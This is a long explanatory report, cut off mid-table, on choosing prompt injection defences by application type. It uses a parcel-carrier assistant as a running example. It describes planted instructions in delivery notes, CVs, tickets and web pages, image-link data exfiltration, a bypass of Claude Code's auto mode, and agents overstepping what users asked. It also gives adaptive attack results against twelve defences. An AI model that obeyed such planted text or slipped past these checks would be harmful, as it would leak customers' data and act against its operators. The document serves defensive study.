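# Matching prompt injection controls to the type of application

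## Prompt injection and the four kinds of control

Prompt injection is an attack on applications built around large language models (LLMs), the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. An attacker places text in a model's input that makes the model act for the attacker rather than for its operator (the company that runs the application) or its user. The name dates from 2022. Companies have since connected models to mailboxes, customer records and payment systems, so an attack that once made a chatbot print something silly can now leak data or send a refund to the wrong person. OWASP, a software security non-profit, ranks prompt injection first on its list of risks for LLM applications.

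Prompt injection has no known complete defence, only partial ones that differ mainly in where they act. How operators should prioritise them depends on what an application reads and what it can do.

### What a model receives

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It takes in a sequence of tokens, predicts the next one, adds it to the end and repeats. The context window is the stretch of text it can take in at one time, and it holds all the information the model can use beyond what it learned in training.

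Suppose a parcel carrier has a support assistant on its website. The carrier writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precede every conversation, such as "never give one customer's details to another". If the assistant has retrieval, ordinary software searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the customer's question and pastes them into the context window. If it has tools, the model can write a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a function (look up a shipment) and its inputs (the tracking number). The surrounding software, not the model, runs the function and pastes the result into the context window, and the model continues from there. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 78 papers, describes this as a loop, and each pass can bring in text that nobody at the carrier has seen.

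A language model receives the system prompt, user messages and tool results as one stream of tokens. Software inserts role tags to mark which passage is which, and developers train models to give each type a different level of authority. The tags are themselves tokens, so they work only if the model has learned to follow them.

Databases can enforce a boundary between commands and user text. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an ordinary web form and a badly written application runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the visitor's text separate from the command, so the database engine can never interpret it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that LLMs have no equivalent because the model only ever predicts the next token.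 Telephone networks once had a similar weakness because control signals travelled on the same line as voices, and callers could whistle them. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts how a new standard fixed this in the 1980s by moving the signals to a separate channel, which current language models lack.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how weak the tags are with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. They trained it on identical web text wrapped in different tags, so it could learn only the effect of the tags. They then ran it on a chat about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The model's own reasoning passages scored 85% as "reasoning" with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the whole conversation tagged as user text, so writing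 style counted for more than the tags. In a separate test of 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe found the least confusion about the source to 70% where it found the most. Probes need access to a model's internals, so these results are weaker evidence about closed commercial models, but they do give a mechanism for what David C describes.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and two neighbours

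In a direct injection, the person using the application types the attack. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* gives the example of a translation app whose user tells it to print a taunt instead of translating.

In an indirect injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that the application reads, such as a web page, an email or a tool result. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker typed the prompt. Greshake and colleagues showed that an outsider could reach other people's sessions, without any access to them, by planting text where an application was likely to retrieve it. They tested this on Bing Chat, which could read the page open in Microsoft's Edge browser, and found that text invisible to a human visitor still steered the model. In David C's example, a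 job applicant hides an instruction in a CV, and the recruiter's screening model approves the applicant for interview.

The distinction between the two types is not always clear. Greshake and colleagues also describe users who copy text from an attacker's website and paste it into a chatbot, so that the user enters a prompt the attacker wrote. For choosing defences, the more useful category is untrusted content, meaning any text that someone outside the operator's control could have written or altered.

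Jailbreaking means getting a model to break its own safety rules. Soon after ChatGPT's release, users did this by drawing the model into a fictional scenario in which it had no restrictions. Jailbreaking doesn't require an application to hijack or a third party to steal from; the user wants an answer that the model's developer trained it to withhold. In a passage quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, Willison (2024), who coined the term "prompt injection", reserves it for attacks that depend on an application joining untrusted text to an application developer's trusted prompt. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* instead classifies jailbreaking as a form of injection, but it also notes that preventing jailbreaks takes continual updates to the model's training, which is work for the model's developer. An operator can do a great deal about injection without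 changing the model, so Willison's narrower definition is the better one for operators.

Plain false content is a separate problem. Greshake and colleagues mention search chatbots that cited each other's mistakes with no attacker involved. If the carrier's help page gives last year's refund deadline, the assistant will repeat it while working as intended. An attacker can also plant false content, and a detector that looks for hidden instructions will miss it because it contains none.

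### Four places to put a control

The four kinds of control act at different points in a single run. Input controls work on text before or as the model reads it, using detectors, filters and marks that label untrusted content. Architectural controls are limits that ordinary software enforces on what the model can read, call or change, whatever the model outputs. Output controls check the model's output before anyone sees it or any system executes it. Oversight controls cover the system as a whole, through human approval, monitoring, logging and the ability to undo actions.

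Suppose the carrier's assistant can look up shipments and change deliveries. A customer logs in, asks where her parcel is, and asks to have it sent to her office instead. The shipment record includes a free-text delivery note from the sender, who is an attacker. The note is written to make the assistant send the customer's home address and phone number to an outside website.

Before the note enters the context window, a detector scans it and software wraps it in marks that label it as untrusted. The detector may miss an injection if the wording is new to it, and the model may ignore the marks.

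If both fail and the model follows the attacker's instructions, the architectural limits still hold, however persuasive the note is. The lookup function returns only shipments on the logged-in customer's account, and it leaves out the phone number because answering delivery questions doesn't require it. The redirect function accepts only addresses that the customer has already confirmed. These limits don't protect the home address, which the assistant needs to do its job.

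The hijacked model then writes a reply with an image link that contains the home address. If the customer's browser loaded the image, it would send that address to the attacker's server. Such a link is an outbound channel, which is any way for data to leave the system. An output control removes links to unfamiliar sites before the reply appears. That control may well be ordinary software too, but it inspects a particular reply, whereas the phone number was out of the model's reach from the start.

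Oversight addresses the remaining risk. A staff member approves the redirect if the parcel is valuable, and the carrier can undo it until the van leaves. The logs show a stripped link, which someone can trace to the delivery note and then to the sender's other parcels. David C similarly recommends logging failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their early failures leave traces.

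Architectural controls are the firmest of the four kinds, but they can fail if the rule they enforce has a gap. Anthropic had limited Claude's web-fetching tool to addresses the user had typed or a search had returned. In July 2026 Willison described a gap in that rule, which also let the tool follow links on pages it had already fetched. A researcher built a site where the model's path from link to link spelled out the user's name and employer. The software had enforced the rule correctly, and Anthropic closed the gap by tightening the rule.

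Besides these four controls, there is trained resistance, a model's learned tendency to ignore injected instructions. The carrier gets it with the model but can't set its level or inspect how it works, and the next version of the model may behave differently. It is still worth having. Willison reports a public challenge in which people made 6,000 attempts to extract a secret from an email assistant running Claude Opus 4.6, with some anti-injection rules in its prompt, and nobody succeeded. He adds that this guarantees nothing against a more sophisticated attacker. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) question whether training teaches models to tell roles apart or only to recognise familiar attacks.

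### A second model that screens tool calls

Some defences seem to fit several kinds of control. In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a second model examines tool calls that could do real damage and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* places this check at the "output layer" and also describes it as a substitute for a human approver.

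Auto mode's screening model is an output control, because it checks what the agent has produced before the software carries it out. It isn't reliable enough to count as architectural, since it let through 17% of a small set of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. It isn't oversight either, although it does a job that people used to do. Auto mode's architectural control is ordinary software that removes web pages and file contents from the screening model's input, so an injection hidden there can't reach the model directly. Its oversight control is a rule that the system stops and turns to a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

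A screen of this kind can also miss attacks that are not prompt injection. In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a way to bypass auto mode that he claims works 80% of the time. Willison first classified it as prompt injection, then accepted a reader's correction, since the agent had not followed a planted instruction. The agent had run code without detecting that the code would load a malicious file from an archive the agent had just unpacked.

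### Four types of application

A customer chatbot reads its system prompt and customers' messages and produces text. The carrier's simplest assistant answers questions about prices and opening hours and cannot look anything up. According to guidance from the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, the main concerns for this type are manipulated answers and leaks of sensitive operational details.

A retrieval system, often called RAG (retrieval-augmented generation), also reads documents that software fetches for each question, but it still only answers questions. The carrier's second version uses help pages, depot notices and merchants' shipping terms, and outsiders wrote some of these documents.

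An agent works towards a goal over several steps, choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. The third version looks up shipments, redirects parcels and issues refunds. Chu (2026) stresses in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that agents also keep memory between sessions, so planted text can take effect weeks after it arrives.

In a multi-model pipeline, the output of one model call becomes the input of another with a different role. The carrier's fourth version uses one model to summarise claim emails, another to decide on compensation and a third to write to the customer. An orchestrator, which can be a model or a program, divides the work and combines the results. The system's safety then depends largely on whether the deciding model accepts the summary without an independent check. An agent with a screening model is also a small pipeline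 by this definition, so the number of models is a poor measure of how safe a system is.

Who counts as an outsider also depends on the application. Wang, Li and colleagues' review treats the user's prompt as trusted input. That makes sense for an agent working on its owner's behalf, but on the carrier's public website the user could be anyone.

### What a test of a defence has to report

The basic measure is attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal in a given test. Testers should specify the goal, because "the address left the system" and "the model mentioned the planted text" produce very different counts. A rate per attempt also understates the risk if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 1% and a hundred attempts,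 that is about 63%.

Real attackers do better than this formula predicts, because they learn from their failures. Anyone reporting test results therefore has to say whether the attacks were adaptive, meaning designed or tuned against the specific defence being tested. In his series of posts *Prompt injection*, Willison summarises a 2025 paper on adaptive attacks against twelve published defences. Most of the defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

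The same caution applies to a more recent result in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which describes an evaluation by an outside firm, Trajectory Labs. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, but the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each. Zero successes in 72 independent trials would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of around 4%. The attacks were also tuned against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than adapted to the models or the screen under test. The result is good, but it doesn't show what a determined attacker could do with time to study auto mode itself.

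Evaluations should also report lost usefulness, such as harmless requests blocked, tasks left unfinished, and extra time and cost. Anthropic reports that its screen's fast first check, used alone, blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 1.8% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. Adding a slower check, which reconsiders whatever the fast one flags, cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 5.7%. Which setup is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

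Wang and colleagues tested eight defences in their review and found none that combined trustworthiness, usefulness and speed. Some of the stricter ones cost up to three times as much to run as an unprotected agent. They also found that many defences score well on existing benchmarks because those benchmarks rarely require an agent to act on information it finds during a task, so a defence can suppress that information without lowering its score. The parcel carrier would notice the loss quickly, because an assistant that ignores every delivery note to avoid the attacker's will also miss the one explaining that the recipient has moved.

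## What decides which control comes first

No operator can run every control at full strength, because detectors block honest customers, approvals take staff time, and strict limits remove features that people want. The parcel carrier therefore has to choose which controls to prioritize. It should base that choice on what its assistant reads, what it can access and what it can do, not on what the carrier calls the product.

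Version A of the assistant is the simple chatbot, which works from fixed instructions. Version B, the retrieval system, reads past support tickets and help pages. Version C is the agent that looks up shipments, issues refunds and rebooks deliveries. Version D has the same data and powers as C but divides the work. An orchestrator passes each request to a retrieval model that finds and summarises the records, a policy model that decides what the customer is owed, and a payment model that calls the refund tool. All four sit behind the same "Chat with us" button, and a customer couldn't tell which one was answering.

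### From properties to priorities

A hijacked model has only the powers that the surrounding software gives it. An instruction to pay out $500 does nothing in version A, which has no way to pay, but may well succeed in version C. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that researchers at the security firm Forcepoint rate a browser assistant that can only summarise as low-risk, and one that can send emails, run commands or make payments as a high-impact target.

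However powerful the application is, an attacker also needs a way to place text where the model will read it.

Every attack therefore follows a path from text that an outsider wrote to an effect that harms somebody, and each control restricts one part of that path. Money spent on controlling a part that the application doesn't have is wasted. For example, version A gains nothing from a refund cap, and scanning the documents that version B retrieves for injections would achieve very little if the carrier's own staff wrote all of them.

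Two products with the same label can have quite different paths, so the label can't determine the order of controls. The weakest part of this argument is its assumption that operators know their own application's path. They often don't, because some relevant capabilities are easy to overlook. For example, few people would list "can display an image" as a way to send data out. Working through a fixed list of properties helps operators notice these capabilities.

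| Property | Version A | Version B | Version C | Version D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write what the model reads | The customer in the chat | Also anyone who ever filed a ticket | Also senders, through delivery notes | As C, plus the other models |
| Private data in reach | None | Whatever past tickets contain | Also the customer's shipments | As C, divided among the models |
| Outbound channels | The reply, with its links and images | As A | Also confirmation emails | As C |
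| Actions that cannot be undone | None | None | Paid refunds, delivered parcels | As C |
| What persists between sessions | Nothing | Tickets | Tickets and account notes | As C, plus a shared case file |
| Who bears the harm | Mostly the carrier | Customers named in tickets | Customers, merchants and the carrier | As C |

The change from A to B is larger than it looks. Version B still only answers questions, but it can read every ticket, while the customer asking has a right to see only her own. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem: a program with wide permissions acts on behalf of someone with narrow ones. Logging the assistant in properly doesn't solve it because, as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out, a valid credential may open a system without establishing which actions in it are authorised.

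Tickets persist, so an attacker can file one in March and version B can retrieve it in June to answer another user's question. By then the attacker's account may be closed, and a detector that checks only live messages will miss the text.

The last row of the table affects how honestly an operator counts the harm from an attack. If a customer gets version A to write a rude limerick about the carrier, the carrier is embarrassed and has a strong reason to fix the problem. If version B reveals someone's home address, the victim was never in the conversation and may never learn where the leak came from. An operator that counts only its own losses will underestimate that risk.

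### Two quick tests

Two rules of thumb from 2025 reduce most of this list to a few yes-or-no questions. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. When an application has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction that makes the model collect private data and send it out. This attack fails if any one of the three is missing.

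Willison supports the rule with a list of 14 products in which researchers had demonstrated attacks of this kind, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to ChatGPT Operator in February 2025. He reports that in almost every case the vendor fixed the leak quickly, usually by closing the outbound channel, although several of these vendors train their own models and could have tried to fix the model. The list is one author's collection, so it can't show how common such leaks are, but it is good evidence of which fix vendors choose under pressure. Willison is skeptical of products that promise to detect "95% of attacks", a rate he calls a failing grade in web security.

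Version A passes the test because it has no private data. Version B fails it, although it has no tools that send anything. Outsiders wrote some of the tickets, the tickets contain other customers' details, and a reply can carry those details out in an image link. On a public website, the person chatting may be the attacker and could read the details directly in the reply, which no link filter would prevent. The carrier's best first step with version B is to make the search return only the logged-in customer's tickets.

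Counting tools can't replace the test, because a single tool can combine several capabilities. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, the code-hosting site, built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to models. The connector could read public bug reports that anyone might have written, read private code, and publish proposed changes that exposed the private code.

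The trifecta covers only data theft, as Willison (2025) acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers*. If a planted delivery note made version C cancel every delivery it can reach, no data would leave the carrier's systems, but several hundred people would not get their parcels. Attackers do pursue harms other than data theft. Google found web pages with hidden text meant to make AI assistants delete all the files on a user's machine. Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, lists denial of service and unauthorised transactions among the aims of injections it has found on the web.

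Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the test to cover such cases. An agent may have no more than two of the following properties within one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state (alter something outside the conversation) or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three and can't restart with an empty context window, the agent needs supervision through human approval or some other reliable check.

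Meta applies the rule to an email assistant that a spam message tries to hijack. The developer can let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A, or run it in a test environment with no real data, which removes B. The developer can also restrict C by letting it write only to trusted recipients or by having a person check each draft. An agent may also change its configuration partway through a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

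Version C of the carrier's assistant has all three properties. The carrier could remove property A by having the refund step read only structured fields, such as scan times and declared value, and not the free text that senders and customers write. Or it could restrict property C by having the assistant prepare refunds for staff to release. Removing property B is not practical, because the assistant needs access to the refund system to handle refunds.

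Willison likes the rule a lot but soon found a problem with it. Meta's diagram originally marked every pair of properties as "safe", including untrusted input together with the power to change state. An agent with that pair can do damage without seeing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any sensitive system as well as private data, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter, such as those in a sealed-off test environment. Meta also relabeled the pairs "lower risk".

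Ayzenberg's reply is sound, but it depends heavily on how developers interpret the word "sensitive". A developer who reads B as only "private data" will conclude that a refund bot with no access to customer records satisfies the rule, even though strangers could make it issue refunds. Limiting the rule to one session creates another gap. If version C reads a hostile ticket on Monday and saves a summary to the customer's account notes, a new session on Tuesday may appear to have no untrusted input. Developers can close this gap by treating stored notes as untrusted whenever an outsider's text went into them, but they must record where each note came from.

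Neither test involves amounts. A $5 voucher and a $50,000 transfer both count as changing state.

### Rough numbers

Expected harm can be estimated as:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose attackers make 10 attempts on a payment agent, each with a 2% chance of success, and each success costs $50,000. The expected harm is 10 × 0.02 × $50,000 = $10,000. A filter that stops 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed cuts the chance of success to 0.2% and the expected harm to $1,000. A cap of $50 per action, with no filter, cuts the expected harm to 10 × 0.02 × $50 = $10.

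The controls also differ in how likely a loss is and how large it would be, which the averages don't show. Without controls, there is about an 18% chance that at least one of the ten attempts succeeds. The filter reduces that chance to about 2%, but a successful attempt still costs $50,000. With the cap, the chance stays at about 18%, but each success costs $50, which most companies could easily absorb.

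An attacker can also change the terms of the formula. If the control is the filter, the attacker can restore the original $10,000 by making ten times as many attempts, which takes little effort if software makes them, or by finding a wording that the filter misses. If it is the cap, restoring that figure takes a thousand times as many attempts, and better wording doesn't help.

The cap applies per action, so a hijacked agent could still reach $50,000 by issuing a thousand $50 refunds. The carrier also needs a limit on the total per customer per day, and probably another on the total for the whole assistant.

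These figures favour the architectural control because the invented case involves a large sum of money that software can limit. Version A has no such sum to limit. Suppose 10,000 visitors try to make it say something silly, 2% succeed, and each success costs the carrier $1 in embarrassment. The expected harm is $200, and the carrier can reduce it only with a better model, an input filter or a check on the replies. Those controls come first for version A, and they needn't be expensive.

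The harm from a leaked address in version B can't be capped at $50. Software can still reduce it by limiting whose addresses the model can reach, but the carrier can't put a convincing dollar figure on the remaining harm. The formula is more useful for showing which term a control changes than for estimating losses in dollars.

Attempts are the hardest term to measure. Google is one of the few to have tried measuring them directly, in a study published in April 2026. Its researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages, for well-known injection phrases. They used Google's Gemini model to judge the intent of each match and checked the results by hand. Most of the raw matches were harmless, and many were articles about prompt injection. The rest included pranks, notes from site owners to AI summarisers, efforts to promote a business,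 and text meant to keep AI agents away. Text on one site was meant to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of matches were meant to steal data or destroy files.

Google's researchers repeated the scan on several versions of the archive and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. They described the attacks as unsophisticated, mostly the work of individual site owners running experiments or pranks. Help Net Security reports slightly more worrying findings from Forcepoint, including a page with the full details of a PayPal transaction, written for agents that can make payments. Forcepoint also found the same text templates on several domains, which it takes as a sign of organised tooling.

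The 32% is a relative rise over three months in a category whose absolute size Google doesn't give, and the search could detect only known phrases. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media. The bigger limitation for the carrier is that its attackers don't need the public web. They can put instructions in a delivery note or a ticket, which a web archive wouldn't record. The scan is a reason to expect more attempts on assistants that browse, but it doesn't provide a figure the carrier can use in the formula.

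### How published schemes sort applications

AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, from Amazon's cloud business, comes closest to sorting by properties. It uses two of them. Agency is the range of actions the system may take, and autonomy is how far it acts without a person. The matrix has four scopes, which AWS illustrates with a calendar assistant:

- Scope 1, no agency: the assistant finds free times, and the user books the meeting.
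- Scope 2, prescribed agency: it proposes a time and sends the invitation once the user approves.
- Scope 3, supervised agency: the user asks for a meeting, and the assistant books it without checking back.
- Scope 4, full agency: it notices in a meeting summary that six people agreed to meet on Friday, and it books the session without anyone asking.

For each scope, AWS lists controls under six headings: identity, data and memory, logging, controls on the agent and model, limits on action, and orchestration. The requirements grow with the scope. For logging, AWS calls for local activity logs in Scope 1, also a record of human decisions in Scope 2, a record of the agent's reasoning in Scope 3, and continuous analysis of its behaviour in Scope 4. AWS also links agency with controls that set boundaries and permissions, and autonomy with oversight.

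Version C falls into Scope 2 if staff approve every refund and Scope 3 if they don't, a useful distinction that would be lost if both were just called "agents". The matrix works less well for version B, which belongs in Scope 1 with the least dangerous systems because it is read-only, even though it fails Willison's test. Neither agency nor autonomy depends on who wrote the text that the model reads. *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025) proposes adding more dimensions to the four scopes.

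A later AWS article, *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, ranks the controls for agents. Fixed limits outside the model come first, and the scope determines how strict they should be. An agent with a good record on a particular kind of task can be given more freedom, but some limits should be permanent because the actions they prevent would have unacceptable consequences. This effectively orders controls by how much harm a successful attack would do. AWS sells a product that enforces such limits, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the product.

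Cisco's *AI security reference architectures* groups threats and remedies by type of application, with separate sections for chatbots, retrieval applications and agents. But its advice also depends on an application's properties. In the retrieval section, Cisco notes that developers can skip one measure, separating instructions from data, if all the documents come from trusted sources.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also planned to sort largely by label. Its SP 800-53 is a general catalogue of security controls, and an overlay adapts it to one kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* sets out five planned overlays, for generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems and AI developers. NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS on 20 October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to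 write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

By 2 December 2026, more than fifteen months after the concept paper, NIST had not posted the single-agent or multi-agent overlay on the project's website. It had posted only an annotated outline for predictive AI, which covers uses such as reviewing CVs and assessing credit. Operators who have an agent to secure can't wait for these documents.

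The line between the two missing overlays may also cause trouble. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* distinguishes multi-agent systems from single agents mainly by the presence of several agents that coordinate, so versions C and D would fall under different overlays although they can issue the same refunds. Under NIST's newer principles for agent identity, organisations are instead to apply the principles based on the risk of the agent's transactions, its environment, and the data, tools and skills it can use, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

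### Whether labels are easier to audit

The best argument for labels is that they are easy to administer. A company with 300 AI applications can categorise them all in an afternoon and give the list to an auditor, who checks each entry against a standard set of controls. Tracing who can write to each data source takes much longer, and the answer changes whenever a developer connects something new. Familiar procedures are also useful. NIST justifies its overlays partly by saying that many organisations already use the SP 800-53 controls and have processes for assessing them.

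Labels are easy to audit only if people agree on them, and sources classify calendar assistants differently. Cisco lists personal assistants that manage schedules under chatbots. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST's concept paper gives an office copilot that creates calendar entries as an example of an agent. In AWS's matrix, a calendar assistant can fall into any of the four scopes. An auditor who relied on the label could approve three different sets of controls for the same product.

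The properties are mostly facts that someone can look up. They can check whether the assistant's credential allows it to issue refunds, and find the maximum amount in the payment system's settings. Software could do part of the checking. Meta suggests that each tool declare which of the three properties it brings, so that the system can allow an action, block it or ask for approval when a combination breaks the rule. An auditor could read the same declarations.

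Labels are still useful for a first sort, and NIST's overlays let organisations modify and supplement controls for a particular system. The carrier could start every customer chatbot on a standard set of controls and repeat the property check whenever someone adds a data source, a tool or memory. Without that repeat check, version B could gain a refund button and become version C but keep its old controls, because the register would still list it as a customer chatbot.

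## How far input filters and trained resistance hold

All four versions of the carrier's assistant read text that outsiders wrote, so all four can use a detector, marks on untrusted text, and a model that its developer trained to resist injection. These defences take little work to add and don't remove features that customers want. But all three can fail because they depend on a model correctly interpreting text that the attacker chooses.

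### How each defence works

A detector is a separate model that sorts text into safe and unsafe. When version C fetches a shipment record, software sends the delivery note to the detector first. If the detector's score is above a set threshold, the software drops the note or replaces it with a warning. Developers usually build a detector by further training a small language model on a mixture of harmless text and known attacks. They assume that new attacks will resemble old ones, and that even a model that sees little of the context can tell an attack from honest text. Detectors work better if attackers can't see the score, because attackers can use it to check whether a rewording has brought them closer to evading detection.

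Spotlighting leaves the note in place but marks it, either with special delimiters around it or with an unusual character between its words. The system prompt tells the model to treat marked text as information and never as instructions. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) describes a variant that marks the trusted text instead. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. Both methods rest on the assumption that attackers succeed by distracting the model from its task, so they do much less against an attacker who presents the harmful step as part of the task.

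Instruction-hierarchy training changes the model itself. The developer ranks the sources of text, typically the system prompt first, then the user, then tool results. It then produces many conversations in which these sources conflict and trains the model to follow the higher-ranked one. This assumes that the model can tell which source a passage came from, which is doubtful because Ye and colleagues found that writing style counted for more than role tags. It also assumes that the training conversations cover whatever attackers will try.

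GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model and an early example of this training, did poorly even against attacks that nobody had adapted to it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites attack success rates of 68% and 75% on two benchmarks. Newer models do far better.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Nasr and Carlini's team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Theirs is the study of twelve published defences that Willison summarised. Two of the twelve (RPO, an optimised safety prompt, and Circuit Breakers, a training method) were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks. The other ten were aimed at prompt injection:

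- Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, which change only the prompt.
- StruQ and MetaSecAlign, which train the model to ignore instructions in the data it reads.
- Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor, which are detectors.
- Data Sentinel and MELON, which rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know.

Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while it reads the untrusted text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has presumably redirected it. MELON runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request in the second run with a harmless request to summarise the tool results. If the same tool call appears in both runs, it probably came from an instruction in the tool results, because the second run didn't include the user's request.

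The attackers all worked in a loop, proposing a text, running it against the defended system, scoring the result and using the score to write a better one. One automated method used the model's gradients, another trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, and a third had a language model repeatedly rewrite the most promising candidates. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants.

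A fixed set of attacks reportedly succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, and the search method raised that rate to 96%. The reinforcement-learning attack beat StruQ in every case tested, although the goal there was only to make the model print a chosen phrase. Against Data Sentinel, attackers could switch the model from its assigned task to theirs, which it then performed with over 80% accuracy. Attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers.

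The researchers tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks for agents. One of the eight, MetaSecAlign, is itself a specially trained model. These are the results for the other seven, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent:

| Defence | Tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
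| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI Detector | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |

In the last column, a scenario counts as a success if the search found a working text within 800 queries, so the figures are not success rates per attempt. Against detectors, the search could also see the confidence score. The carrier's attackers would rarely have these advantages. But when the search succeeded, it seldom needed close to 800 queries. The median was 13 with no defence, 14 with spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard.

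The choice of model mattered more than most of the added defences. With GPT-5 Mini as the agent, the fixed attack never succeeded, with or without a defence, so an operator who ran only that attack would have concluded that the model was immune. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no defence and in 47% to 81% with a defence added.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences add no robustness. Spotlighting may be an exception, since in their own results it reduced the search's success against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. I would not rely much on that reduction, because the search used only 80 scenarios and its results vary a lot between runs.

 

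On the 29 scenarios that both attempted, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human competitors, taken together, succeeded in all of them. Most individual submissions failed, but the attackers needed only one to work. Against GPT-5 Mini with spotlighting, for example, fewer than 1% succeeded.

Earlier tests missed these weaknesses largely because they used old attacks. In their review, Wang and colleagues found that 14 of 37 papers on attacks used automated optimisation, while developers of defences still tested mainly against hand-written templates. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of Attention Tracker, a detector that ranked every attack above all harmless text on standard benchmarks. On another benchmark it missed 69% of attacks, and after a trivial change to the attacks it missed all of them.

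The twelve defences did not include any that fix the agent's plan before it reads untrusted text, because the attacks could not have worked against such defences in most of the scenarios.

### Rates for current models

Trained resistance has improved considerably since 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model against GPT-Red, an automated attacker. Nasr and colleagues had argued that training on a fixed set of attacks fails. In their view, only training that generates new attacks as it goes has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it generates. OpenAI appears to be attempting this second approach with GPT-Red.

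On OpenAI's internal test, which also uses GPT-Red, the share of indirect attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of eighteen. The security firm Gray Swan ran an outside test with 1,810 attacks from its public competitions. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra. If the attempts were independent, the success rate per attempt would have fallen from about 2.1% to 0.6%, a factor of about three and a half. The internal test probably overstates Astra's resistance, because its attacks come from the same source as the training.

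Anthropic reports lower attack success rates on Gray Swan's benchmark. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, shows that model matching or outperforming Opus 5 on every injection test it reports.

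These figures don't support a precise ranking of the two companies. Anthropic's chart gives GPT-5.6 Sol a rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts and OpenAI's card gives it 27.0%, so the two tests must have differed. OpenAI's version also replays attacks that Gray Swan collected by April, months before Astra's release, so it doesn't measure what an attacker could do by working on Astra directly.

An average across a benchmark also hides large differences between surfaces, the ways a model reads and acts, such as chat, code or a web browser. VentureBeat took separate figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model, for coding and for graphical computer use, where the model looks at a screen and clicks as a person would. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Anthropic's result for browsing.

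| Surface | Model | Attempts | Attack success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
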